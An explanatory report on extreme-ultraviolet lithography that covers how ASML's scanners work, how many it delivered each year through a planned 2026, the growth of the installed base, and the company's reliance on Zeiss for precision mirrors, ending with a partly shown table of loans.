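# Production growth of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines

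## What an EUV scanner does and why advanced chips need it

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines, called EUV scanners. Chipmakers need them for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors and memory used in AI data centres. ASML's output of scanners therefore affects how many of these chips the world can make. The size of the effect depends on what a scanner does to a wafer and how many times each wafer must go through one.

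### Printing a chip layer by layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a modern design can have up to 100, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The factory, or fab, builds the stack on a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. One wafer may hold a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones.

Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, and ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describe much the same cycle for every layer. The fab deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material and covers it with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist from a master copy called a mask, or reticle. The usual kind of resist becomes soluble where light strikes it. The fab bakes and develops the wafer, which washes those areas away and leaves a stencil, then uses reactive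 gases to etch the film through the openings. For some layers it also fires ions into the wafer to tune how well parts of it conduct. The fab then strips off the leftover resist, deposits the next film and begins again. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

The mask carries its pattern at four times the final size, according to Brainport Eindhoven, the promotional body for ASML's home region. The scanner's optics shrink the image onto a small patch of the wafer, then the scanner moves the wafer and prints the next patch, until the whole wafer is covered. An EUV pass is one such exposure of a whole wafer in an EUV scanner, so a chip with 20 EUV layers, each exposed once, needs 20 passes per wafer. Older machines that use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light print the remaining layers, which are the majority even on the most advanced chips.

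### What sets the smallest feature

A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the finest detail that a lithography machine can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. It equals the sine of the angle between the cone's axis and its edge, multiplied by the refractive index of the material between the optics and the wafer. A sine never exceeds 1, so a machine working in air cannot have an NA above 1. Immersion DUV scanners reach 1.35 by holding a thin layer of water under the lens, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

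The last term, k1, covers everything else, such as the shape of the illumination, the chemistry of the resist, and deliberate distortions of the mask that cancel out optical errors. Engineers can lower it, but ASML puts the physical limit at 0.25. Diffraction sets this limit. A mask pattern of evenly spaced lines splits the light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get closer together. The optics must catch at least two beams to form an image of the lines. With the illumination tilted as far as possible, two beams just fit through opposite edges of the optics when the distance from one line to the next is λ/(2NA). If lines and gaps are equally wide, each line is half that distance, or 0.25 × λ/NA.

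| Scanner | Wavelength (nm) | NA | λ/NA (nm) | Limit at k1 = 0.25 (nm) | Quoted resolution (nm) | k1 this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 143 | 35.7 | 38 or better | 0.27 |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 40.9 | 10.2 | 13 | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 24.5 | 6.1 | 8 | 0.33 |

The resolution quoted for immersion DUV comes from specifications reproduced in Environmental Expert's *ASML Veldhoven*, and the resolutions for the two EUV types come from ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

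EUV light has a wavelength about 14 times shorter than that of immersion DUV, but EUV optics gather a much narrower cone of light, which reduces the net gain for a low-NA machine to a factor of about 3.5. High-NA machines recover some of the loss with bigger mirrors.

Immersion DUV came close to its resolution limit early. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) gives a demonstrated resolution of 36.5 nanometres, within about 2 percent of the physical limit. Later immersion machines could become faster and align their layers better, but none could print noticeably finer lines in one exposure. The EUV types still have some room to improve before their k1 reaches the limit of 0.25.

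None of these widths match the names of chip generations, because those names long ago stopped being measurements of anything on the chip. Chipmakers use low-NA scanners, which have a resolution of 13 nanometres, for the "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm" generations.

### Why EUV replaced multi-patterning

Chipmakers used multi-patterning to print finer patterns than a single immersion exposure allows. Suppose a layer needs lines 40 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. An immersion scanner cannot resolve them, since its limit is about 71 nanometres, but it can print every second line, at a spacing of 80. The fab etches those lines, recoats the wafer, and exposes it through a second mask whose pattern is offset by 40 nanometres, so that the new lines fall in the gaps between the old ones. Other versions use three or four exposures, or grow thin films along the sides of printed lines so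 that each line turns into two.

Every additional exposure needs its own mask and its own round of coating, developing and etching. It must also align precisely with the existing pattern, because if the second set of lines is a few nanometres off, gaps close and circuits short. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that a 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV alone and nine with EUV. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has produced 7 nm chips for Huawei without EUV, so the case for EUV at that generation rests on cost, speed and yield. That case gets stronger as lines move closer together and each layer needs more DUV exposures.

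Low-NA EUV scanners now have the same problem, because they need two or more exposures to print layers with details finer than 13 nanometres. A high-NA scanner can print many of these layers in one exposure. But it costs far more, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that two low-NA exposures may still be cheaper than one high-NA exposure. Chipmakers are therefore adopting high-NA machines at different speeds. Intel already uses them for advanced chips, according to *High-NA EUV每台要價124億 4大晶片巨頭搶著要 ASML前景光明* (魏, 2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times, and SK Hynix intends to start volume production of memory with them in 2028. Samsung has also chosen 2028, and TSMC 2030, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026). Until then, low-NA scanners will do nearly all of the world's EUV printing.

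### The path of the light

Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including the glass used in lenses. Air absorbs it too, according to TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is* (TRUMPF makes the laser that drives the light source). The light therefore travels through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors where a DUV scanner uses lenses. Ordinary polished metal would not work, so each mirror has more than 100 thin layers of material that together reflect a useful share of the light, though some is lost at every reflection.

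The light begins in the source, where laser pulses hit droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into a plasma that emits EUV light. A large curved mirror, the collector, focuses this light into the illuminator, another set of mirrors that shapes the beam and spreads it evenly before it reaches the mask. The illuminator has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tons, according to Zeiss's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025). Zeiss, a German optics company, supplies the mirrors only to ASML.

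The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing material laid over it in the pattern of the circuit. The bare areas reflect the light, and the material absorbs the rest. The projection optics, another series of mirrors, then shrink the patterned beam and focus it on the wafer. The intense light warms the optics by thousandths of a degree, which is enough to distort the image, and small motors continually adjust the mirrors' positions to compensate.

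At any moment the beam lights up only a narrow strip of the mask. To print the whole pattern, one stage sweeps the mask through the beam while a second moves the wafer in step, at a quarter of the speed in a low-NA machine. This sweeping motion is why the machine is called a scanner. A robotic handler passes wafers in and out of the vacuum, and the scanner has two wafer stages so that it can measure one wafer while exposing another. High-NA optics shrink the pattern eightfold in the direction of the sweep, compared with fourfold for low-NA optics. A mask of the same size therefore covers only half the area per exposure, so each wafer needs twice as many exposures, and ASML had to build much faster stages to make up for the lost time.

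### One maker, few buyers

ASML describes itself in its *Strategic report* as the only manufacturer of EUV lithography systems, and no competitor sells one. The nearest thing to a rival is a Chinese prototype that Reuters reported in December 2025 (*Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, an encyclopedia article). Export restrictions have kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019, which gives the country a strong motive to build its own.

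There are also few buyers. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan, which makes chips to order for Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others. Samsung of South Korea makes both processors and memory. SK Hynix, also South Korean, and the American company Micron make memory, and Intel makes mainly processors. The buyers use the machines in leading-edge fabs, which are plants that run the newest processes for logic chips or for advanced memory.

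Estimates of an EUV scanner's price vary. Tom's Hardware puts the current low-NA model at roughly $180 million, but the same article describes a $7.9 billion order from SK Hynix for about 30 scanners, or more than $260 million each. ASML's accounts support the higher figure. Its 2025 EUV revenue, divided by the number of EUV machines that revenue covers, comes to about €240 million (some $270 million) each, and excluding the few high-NA machines lowers that only slightly. The $180 million figure is probably older or excludes some extras. A high-NA scanner costs $380 million to $400 million. Prices may well rise further. Hsiao (2026) reported in July, in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*, that ASML was planning an increase over TSMC's objections.

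### How to count scanners

"The number of EUV scanners" can mean either a year's deliveries or the installed base, which is all the EUV scanners in customers' factories. The installed base prints the chips. For example, if chipmakers own 300 scanners and ASML delivers 60 more in a year, capacity grows by a fifth. If ASML delivers another 60 the following year, its annual output is unchanged, but the world's capacity grows again, by a sixth.

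ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the lithography systems of all types it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. It also sells upgrades that make machines already in the field faster. Upgrades and maintenance brought in a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The installed base of a new technology can be very small. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten high-NA systems in operation at four customers in September 2026, with three more in transit or being installed.

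ASML counts a scanner as shipped when it leaves the factory and as recognised when the sale enters the accounts. The two dates are normally close together. When demand exceeded capacity in 2021, however, ASML began to rely on what it calls fast shipments, which skip some of the factory tests and leave final testing to the customer's site (ASML, 2022). *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders*, in Optics & Photonics News, estimates that this gives the customer a working machine up to a month sooner. ASML cannot book the revenue until the customer formally accepts the machine.

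The gap between machines shipped and machines recognised as revenue may be only one in a single quarter, but it can be substantial over a year. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the third quarter of 2022 lists 13 EUV systems shipped and 12 recognised. According to ASML, fast shipments of all types of machine in 2022 pushed about €3.1 billion of revenue into 2023, against total sales of €21.2 billion. Writers on the industry often mix up the two counts. Tom's Hardware, for example, describes as "shipped" the number of EUV scanners that ASML's *Financial performance* lists as recognised in 2025. A shipped machine may also need long assembly before it prints its first wafer. Intel says assembling a high-NA scanner on site takes 250 engineers six months.

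## How many scanners ASML has delivered each year

ASML delivered only a few EUV scanners a year until the mid-2010s. It recognised sales of 42 in 2021 and 48 in 2025, and it plans to ship about 65 low-NA scanners in 2026. Most of the growth falls between 2017 and 2021 and in the planned increase for 2026, with four fairly flat years in between.

The table counts recognised sales. For 2022 and 2023 it also gives shipments, because the two counts moved in opposite directions in those years. The sales figures for 2021 and 2022 come from ASML's *Annual Report 2022*, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's report on its 2025 finances. The 2022 shipments come from Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), and both 2023 figures come from Statementdog's transcript of the Q4 2023 call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2024). The figures for years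 before 2021 are the ones people in the industry usually quote, and are less certain.

| Year | Recognised | Of which high-NA | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | a few a year, perhaps 20 in all | 0 | |
| 2017 | about 11 | 0 | |
| 2018 | about 18 | 0 | |
| 2019 | about 26 | 0 | |
| 2020 | about 31 | 0 | |
| 2021 | 42 | 0 | |
| 2022 | 40 | 0 | 54 |
| 2023 | 53 | 0 | 42 |
| 2024 | 44 | 2 | |
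| 2025 | 48 | 4 | |
| 2026 (plan) | | | about 65 low-NA, plus some high-NA |

### From development tools to volume production

ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV scanner, the NXE:3100, in 2010, and built only about half a dozen of that model. Chipmakers and research institutes used these machines to develop resists, masks and processes, not to make chips for sale. Volume production took most of the decade to begin, mainly because the light source was too weak to expose wafers fast enough to be economical. Samsung began making chips in volume with EUV in late 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019.

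Deliveries had started to climb by then, because a chipmaker must install and test its scanners well before a new process goes into production. They nearly quadrupled between 2017 and 2021. More factories were using EUV, and each was using it for more of the chip. According to ASML, chipmakers planned more EUV layers for each new generation of logic chips as they gained confidence in the technology, and memory makers began to adopt it too. ASML was also changing models. Of the 42 scanners it recognised revenue for in 2021, 16 belonged to the older NXE:3400 family and 26 were the newer NXE:3600D. All 40 in 2022 were the newer model.

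### Shipments peaked in 2022, sales in 2023

ASML shipped 54 scanners in 2022, more than in any earlier year, but recognised sales of only 40, down from 42 in 2021. The difference of 14 came from fast shipments that customers had yet to accept.

In January 2022, ASML expected fast shipments to push revenue from only six EUV scanners into 2023. Counterpoint Research reported in *Increased EUV Shipments Help ASML Deliver Strong Growth in Q2 2022* (2022) that by the middle of the year ASML planned to ship 55 scanners and recognise revenue from 40, because a shortage of parts had led it to rely more on fast shipments. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, blamed the shortage on the after-effects of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and suppliers who could not get materials. Chipmakers wanted more scanners than ASML could deliver. In the last quarter of 2022 it shipped 18, a rate of 72 a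 year.

In 2023, unlike in 2022, ASML recognised revenue on more scanners than it shipped, 53 against 42. Over the two years it shipped 96 and recognised 93, so three more machines were awaiting acceptance at the end of 2023 than at the end of 2021. AllMind AI's *Q4 2023 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call* puts the value of EUV scanners shipped but not yet recognised at €700 million at the end of 2023. At that year's average EUV revenue of about €172 million a machine, this is about four scanners, close to the increase of three. The fourth may date from 2021, since ASML shipped 12 and recognised 11 in the last quarter of that year, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2021 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

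ASML's shipments fell by 22 percent in 2023. Recognised sales rose by a third that year and didn't fall until 2024, when they dropped by 17 percent. Shipments are the better guide to production, so 2023 is the right date for the downturn.

### The fall and the recovery

At the start of 2023 ASML planned to ship around 60 EUV scanners, and Wennink told investors that demand still exceeded capacity, but the company shipped 42. A year later he said the industry was at the bottom of its cycle, with chipmakers running their factories below normal levels and taking time to absorb the machines they had already bought. He called 2024 a transition year. ASML expected to recognise revenue on about as many low-NA scanners as in 2023, or about 53, but the final number was 42. Two high-NA scanners brought the total to 44. Four of those sales were for scanners shipped earlier, so if no machines were awaiting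 acceptance at the end of 2024, ASML shipped only about 40 that year.

Weak demand probably explains more of this than any difficulty in building scanners. ASML had shipped 54 in 2022 even though its suppliers were struggling, and it was still spending on a plan to reach 90 low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. Its demand forecasts were also much too high. In November 2022, its scenarios for 2025 put low-NA sales at 65 in a weak market and 80 in a strong one. It sold 44, fewer than the 48 in the weak-market scenario it had published in 2021. The flat years are therefore poor evidence of how many scanners ASML could have made.

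The total recovered to 48 in 2025. ASML attributes the year's growth mainly to AI. Early in the year, AI was increasing orders from only a few chipmakers, and the threat of tariffs made some buyers wary of committing to new factories. By the end of the year, all three big makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, were benefiting from AI, and demand tied to PCs and smartphones had begun to pick up.

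Four of the 48 were high-NA scanners. ASML took four orders for the first high-NA model in 2018 and another in late 2021, shipped the first modules to a customer just before the end of 2023, and recognised its first two high-NA sales in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports two high-NA sales for 2025, while ASML's annual report gives four. The lower number may be a quarterly figure mistaken for the full-year total. The annual report is the better source, and its 44 low-NA and four high-NA scanners add up to the published total.

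The jump in 2026 came from a sudden change in chipmakers' plans. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a July interview (ASML, 2026) that logic chipmakers were adding capacity for the existing 5, 4 and 3 nm generations and building up 2 nm as fast as they could. High memory prices were pushing memory makers to expand as well. ASML expected its revenue from memory makers to rise by 75 percent in 2026, and its revenue from advanced logic by 25 percent. The chipmakers also had long-term agreements with their own customers, which made it safer to order far ahead. By October, demand exceeded even the extra capacity that ASML had planned for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

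### How fast deliveries have grown

Compound annual growth is the constant yearly rate that would turn the first number in a series into the last:

growth = (last / first)^(1 / years) − 1

Low-NA deliveries rose from about 26 in 2019 to a planned 65 in 2026, a factor of 2.5 over seven years, or 14.0 percent a year. The next table shows the same calculation for other starting years. It excludes high-NA scanners because ASML's figure of 65 for 2026 excludes them too.

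| Starting year | Low-NA scanners that year | Yearly growth to 2025 (44) | Yearly growth to 2026 (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 11 | 18.9% | 21.8% |
| 2019 | about 26 | 9.2% | 14.0% |
| 2021 | 42 | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 2022 | 40 | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 53 | −8.9% | 7.0% |
| 2024 | 42 | 4.8% | 24.4% |

The growth rate of ASML's deliveries depends heavily on the period measured. At the end of 2025, low-NA deliveries had grown by 19 percent a year since 2017, but by only about 1 percent a year since 2021. Adding one more year of data raises the rate since 2021 to 9 percent.

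Starting from an earlier year makes the growth rate even less reliable, because the starting numbers are so small. Growth from one machine in 2010 to 65 in 2026 is 30 percent a year. If the starting number were five, the rate would drop to 17 percent. A forecast should not depend that much on four development tools, none of which made chips for sale.

The 2026 figure counts scanners when they ship, while the earlier figures in the table count them when the sale is recognised. Growth to 2026 is 4.7 percent a year from the 54 scanners shipped in 2022, compared with 12.9 percent from that year's recognised sales. Starting from the 42 shipped in 2023, it is 15.7 percent a year rather than 7.0.

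The periods from 2019 to 2026 and from 2021 to 2026, with growth of 14 and 9 percent a year, are probably the most useful because they start after volume production began and include both a downturn and a boom. They don't measure how fast ASML can expand when it has the orders, because both include years in which it lacked them. Comparing the two busiest years for shipments gives a better indication of that. The 65 low-NA scanners planned for 2026 are 20 percent more than the 54 shipped in 2022.

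### What "growth in 2026" means

The 2026 plan of 65 low-NA scanners is 48 percent above the 44 delivered in 2025. Comparing it with all 48 scanners delivered in 2025 gives growth of only 35 percent, because that total includes four high-NA machines and the plan includes none.

The growth rate for both types together depends on how many high-NA scanners ASML delivers in 2026. Another four would make the total 69, or 44 percent more than in 2025. The number could be higher, because Huang counted 13 high-NA systems in September 2026 and ASML had recognised only six by the end of 2025. If ASML recognises the other seven in 2026, the total will be 72 and growth will be 50 percent, although some of the seven may have left the factory before the year began.

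Fouquet expected ASML's EUV revenue to grow by about 45 percent in 2026. Revenue does not always grow at the same rate as the number of machines. In 2025 EUV revenue rose by 39 percent, to €11.6 billion, while the number of scanners rose by 9 percent, because ASML was selling a more expensive low-NA model and more high-NA machines. In 2026 the two seem to be growing at similar rates. A 45 percent increase would bring EUV revenue to about €16.8 billion, or €234 million to €244 million per machine if ASML delivers 69 to 72 scanners, which is close to the €242 million of 2025. The revenue forecast therefore supports a rise of roughly 45 to 50 percent in the number of machines and suggests that 35 percent is too low.

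The 48 percent growth figure is somewhat uncertain because it compares 65 planned shipments with 44 actual sales. ASML (2026) also describes the 65 as its low-NA capacity for the year, which will equal shipments only if nothing goes wrong. If customers had not accepted five of the 65 machines by the end of December, recognised low-NA sales would be 60, and growth would be 36 percent.

The plan also requires ASML to deliver scanners faster after the first quarter of 2026. It delivered 16 EUV scanners that quarter, counting both types, according to Tom's Hardware. To reach 70 for the year, it would need to deliver 54 more in the remaining three quarters, or 18 in each. ASML delivered 18 in the last quarter of 2022, but it would now have to sustain that pace for nine months.

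### The installed base

ASML recognised sales of 227 scanners from 2021 to 2025. Adding the 86 or so from 2017 to 2020 gives a total of about 313, and including perhaps 20 earlier machines raises it to about 333.

Some of the early machines are certainly out of use. The NXE:3100s were never meant for production, and most of the other machines from before 2017 were development tools that later models soon surpassed. Leaving out everything before 2017 gives an installed base of about 313 at the end of 2025. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of its systems are still in use, which gives a similar figure of 316 (95 percent of 333). The estimate covers every kind of ASML machine, so the agreement is partly luck, but a number much below 300 or above 335 would be hard to justify.

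The installed base grows each year by that year's deliveries, minus any scanners that chipmakers retire:

growth of installed base = (deliveries − retirements) / installed base at the start of the year

The table below starts the count in 2017 and assumes no scanners have been retired since. The 2026 figure of 70 deliveries is the planned 65 low-NA scanners plus five high-NA.

| Year | Deliveries | Change in deliveries | Installed base at year end | Growth of installed base |
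|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 42 | +35% | 128 | +49% |
| 2022 | 40 | −5% | 168 | +31% |
| 2023 | 53 | +33% | 221 | +32% |
| 2024 | 44 | −17% | 265 | +20% |
| 2025 | 48 | +9% | 313 | +18% |
| 2026 (plan) | 70 | +46% | 383 | +22% |

The installed base grows more steadily than yearly deliveries, but more slowly when deliveries suddenly jump. In 2026, deliveries are set to rise by 46 percent and the installed base by only 22 percent, because even 70 new machines are few beside the 313 already in place. From 2021 to 2025, yearly deliveries rose by just 14 percent in total, while the installed base grew to almost two and a half times its size. It grew by a fifth even in 2024, when deliveries fell.

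Counting shipments instead of sales shifts some of this growth earlier. The 14 extra scanners shipped in 2022 were at customers' sites by the end of that year, which puts the installed base closer to 182 than 168. On that basis, it grew by about 42 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023, and the totals for later years hardly change.

Scanners that arrive late in a year also do little work that year. Averaging the totals at the start and end of each year gives 289 scanners in place during 2025 and 348 during 2026, an increase of 20 percent. That is less than half the growth in deliveries. These averages don't account for the time it takes to install a machine.

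If deliveries kept rising by the same percentage every year, growth in the installed base would take several years to approach that percentage. ASML plans 30 percent more low-NA capacity for 2027. With a few high-NA scanners, that would mean about 90 deliveries, which would increase a base of 383 by 23 or 24 percent.

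## The mirrors and ASML's dependence on Zeiss

Every new EUV scanner needs its own set of mirrors, and only Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's semiconductor division, makes them. To ship 30 percent more low-NA scanners in 2027, ASML needs Zeiss to finish about 30 percent more sets of low-NA optics, and to finish them months before the scanners leave the factory. Zeiss can't easily raise output that quickly, because errors much smaller than an atom can matter on these mirrors, and removing them takes repeated rounds of shaping and measuring.

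### How accurate a mirror must be

Light travels to a mirror and back again, so a bump of height h shortens its path by 2h. The same bump on a lens changes the path by only (n − 1)h, where n is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.56 for the fused silica in a DUV scanner. What matters for the image is the size of the error as a fraction of the wavelength:

- EUV mirror: 2h / 13.5 nm = 0.148h
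- DUV lens: 0.56h / 193 nm = 0.0029h

A bump on an EUV mirror therefore does about 50 times as much harm as an equal bump on a DUV lens.

According to *High NA EUV optics*, a 2021 presentation by Gräupner, Kürz and other Zeiss and ASML engineers, Zeiss must control the surface of high-NA mirrors to within 30 picometres (thousandths of a nanometre), about a seventh of the width of a silicon atom. If each of six mirrors had an independent error of that size, the combined error would be 2 × 30 × √6, or about 147 picometres, roughly a ninetieth of the wavelength. By a common rule in optics, an instrument is nearly perfect if its combined error is no more than a fourteenth of the wavelength.

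The scanner must also hold each mirror's angle to within 0.1 nanoradians. Tilting a mirror turns the reflected beam by twice the tilt, so an error of 0.1 nanoradians moves a spot one metre away by 0.2 nanometres. At the distance of the Moon, the spot would move by about eight centimetres.

Zeiss has explained the surface tolerance with two comparisons that give different numbers. Gräupner and colleagues imagine a mirror as large as France with no mountain higher than 15 micrometres. ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024) describes one as large as Germany with no unevenness above 100 micrometres. Scaled down to a mirror a metre across, the first comparison allows about 15 picometres and the second about 120. The first figure, which comes from engineers, is the better guide because the second is an upper limit written for the general public.

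### From glass block to finished optics

The mirror's substrate is a block of special glass or glass-ceramic that barely expands when it warms up. A 10-centimetre-thick block of ordinary glass would grow by about 0.8 nanometres if it warmed by a thousandth of a degree, which is far outside the tolerance. The same block made of a typical low-expansion material would grow by about one picometre.

Machines grind the block to roughly the right curve and then polish it. The curve is not part of a sphere, and on high-NA mirrors it has no rotational symmetry either, so the polisher cannot simply spin the mirror against a matching tool.

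Errors of different widths do different damage. Broad errors in the shape distort the image, which makes lines uneven and shifts them relative to the layer below. Finer roughness scatters light into parts of the image that should be dark, and the finest roughness throws light out of the image altogether. A standard formula gives the share of light that a rough surface scatters:

scattered share = (4πσ / λ)²

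Here σ is the typical (root-mean-square) height of the roughness. Gräupner and colleagues measured between 42 and 61 picometres at several points on a polished high-NA mirror. A mirror scatters about 0.2 percent of the light at a roughness of 50 picometres and would scatter 3.5 percent at 200 picometres, which is still less than the width of a silicon atom.

**Ion-beam figuring.** Polishing tools press on the glass over too wide an area to correct the last small errors. Zeiss removes these in a vacuum with a beam of ions, which knocks atoms off the surface. The beam moves over the mirror and stays longer where the surface is too high:

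depth removed at a point = sum over all beam positions of (removal rate at that point × time spent there)

A computer starts from the latest map of the errors and works backwards to find how long the beam should spend at each position.

An interferometer maps the mirror's surface by comparing light reflected from it with a reference beam. High-NA mirrors are measured in a vacuum chamber because air would distort the result. The refractive index of air falls by about one part in a million for each degree of warming. Over a metre of air, a temperature change of about 30 millionths of a degree would look like a surface error of 30 picometres.

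The mirror then goes back for further correction and measurement. Gräupner and colleagues recorded an error of 0.5 nanometres on one mirror during this process, about 17 times the 30-picometre tolerance. If each round halved the remaining error, four more rounds would bring it almost within tolerance. If each round removed only a quarter, reaching the tolerance would take ten.

**Coating.** Zeiss then deposits the mirror's reflecting layers, alternating between molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce each other when the layers have the right thickness:

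2d × cos θ = λ

In this equation, d is the thickness of one pair of layers and θ is the angle of the incoming light, measured from head-on. For head-on light, d is about 6.75 nanometres, ignoring a small correction for refraction. A single layer is therefore around 3.4 nanometres thick, or about 16 silicon atoms side by side.

Making d one percent too large moves the best-reflected wavelength by 0.135 nanometres, and the mirror reflects well only across a band about half a nanometre wide. All the mirrors must also reflect best at the same wavelength, since light that one mirror absorbs never reaches the next. After coating, Zeiss measures how much light each mirror reflects.

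**Mounting and alignment.** Technicians glue each mirror to its mounts, build it into a module with the motors that move it, and test how the module behaves in motion. The modules go into a stiff frame. A separate frame holds the sensors that track the mirrors' positions, so that the motors' forces don't disturb the measurements. Zeiss then aligns the mirrors with one another and tests the complete optics. Because the optics operate in a vacuum, the work also includes cleaning and leak checks.

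The whole process takes months, according to van Gerven (2026) in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*. High-NA mirrors are even harder to make. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that they are about twice the size of low-NA mirrors and ten times the weight, at several hundred kilograms each, and that machining alone takes months. The high-NA projection optics weigh about 12 tons and have more than 40,000 parts, and the illuminator adds more than six tons and another 25,000 parts.

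### How much light reaches the wafer

A low-NA scanner has about eleven mirrors: one collector, about four in the illuminator and six in the projection optics. The mask adds a twelfth reflection. A good multilayer mirror reflects about 70 percent of the EUV light that hits it, so the share left after N reflections is roughly 0.7 to the power N.

| Light has passed | Reflections so far | Share left |
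|---|---|---|
| Collector | 1 | 70% |
| Illuminator | 5 | 17% |
| Mask | 6 | 12% |
| Projection optics | 12 | 1.4% |

This calculation leaves out the light that the dark parts of the mask absorb. It also uses the same reflectivity for every mirror, although a mirror that light strikes at a shallow angle can reflect more than 70 percent.

Small changes in reflectivity have large effects because they compound at each mirror. At 69 percent instead of 70, the final share of light falls from 1.38 to 1.16 percent, a loss of about a sixth. At 65 percent, well over half would be lost. A batch of slightly poor coatings would slow a scanner noticeably, so Zeiss can't make up for a shortage of good mirrors by shipping mediocre ones.

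Removing two mirrors would roughly double the light at the wafer, since each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it (1 / 0.7² ≈ 2). But designers need enough surfaces to correct the image, and the wide cone of light in a high-NA scanner makes that correction harder. A coating made to reflect 13.5-nanometre light head-on works best at 12.7 nanometres when the light arrives at 20 degrees. The high-NA design therefore uses a central obscuration, in which the beam passes through a hole in the middle of some mirrors. The mirrors can then face each other more directly, which, as Gräupner and colleagues explain, keeps the angles small and lets more light through.

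### Why output is slow to rise

Suppose that measuring is the busiest step. The number of sets of optics that Zeiss can finish is then:

sets per year = (measuring machines × hours each runs per year) / (mirrors per set × measurements per mirror × hours per measurement)

The same equation works for polishing or coating if one of those is the busiest step. Zeiss can raise output by adding machines, which is slow, or by getting each mirror right in fewer rounds. Going from ten measurements per mirror to eight would raise output by a quarter without new equipment. Experience with a design should reduce the number of rounds, so an established low-NA model probably leaves more room for quick gains than the newer high-NA type.

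No supplier sells the most demanding measuring equipment. Zeiss says it worked with ASML to develop the machine that measures high-NA mirrors because nothing suitable existed, and calls it the most complex machine Zeiss has ever produced. The machine weighs 150 tons and, according to Tom's Hardware, has a vacuum chamber measuring 5 by 10 metres and more than 100,000 parts. Low-NA mirrors can be measured with smaller equipment, but Zeiss cannot buy that off the shelf either.

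Long processing times also increase the number of unfinished mirrors in the factory. The average number in progress equals the number finished per year multiplied by the time each takes, in years. For 65 low-NA scanners, Zeiss needs 390 projection mirrors a year. If we assume each takes six months, about 195 would be in progress on average. For 85 scanners the number would be 255, and Zeiss would need floor space, tools and staff for all 255 half a year before the extra mirrors were finished.

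Skilled workers are the hardest resource to add quickly. ASML warns in its annual report that engineers with the right expertise are scarce, that other industries generally can't supply them, and that more complex products require longer training. It says its suppliers have similar trouble. Zeiss spent around ten million working hours on research and development for high-NA optics, equivalent to nearly 6,000 people working for a year. Much of the knowledge gained from that work is difficult to pass on to new employees through a manual.

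### How the two companies share the business

ASML (2025) states in the notes to its accounts that Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of optical columns, the complete optics of a lithography machine, and that ASML is the only customer for them. The companies call this arrangement "two companies, one business". Zeiss can make the columns only in limited numbers, and only at Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany.

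ASML owns 24.9 percent of Zeiss SMT's holding company. It completed the purchase on 29 June 2017, though Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026) dates the stake to 2016, when the companies announced the deal. The stake does not give ASML control, and ASML's accounts state that it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect Zeiss SMT's results. A 2021 framework agreement gives ASML some influence by requiring both companies to approve certain investments in the lithography business. The price ASML pays for optics varies with how well both companies do each year.

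ASML's purchases from Zeiss SMT were €3.33 billion in 2023, €3.95 billion in 2024 and €4.41 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the figures match ASML's accounts. The 2025 purchases were equal to more than a quarter of ASML's cost of sales and about 88 percent of Zeiss SMT's revenue. Most of the rest of that revenue probably comes from mask inspection and repair equipment that Zeiss sells to other companies.

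These purchases don't reliably indicate how many EUV optics Zeiss makes. They rose by 33 percent between 2023 and 2025, while ASML's EUV sales fell from 53 machines to 48. The purchases include lenses for DUV scanners, and the newer EUV optics cost more. ASML may also have bought optics in 2025 for scanners that it sold later.

ASML also finances part of Zeiss's expansion. Under the 2021 agreement, ASML must lend Zeiss SMT money when the investments needed for lithography exceed certain thresholds. The accounts show four loans outstanding at the end of 2025.

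| Loan | Owed at end of 2025 (€ million) | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 agreement | 839.1 | Ten years, interest of at most 1% |
| 2024 agreement | 610.0 | Ten years, interest of at most 1% |
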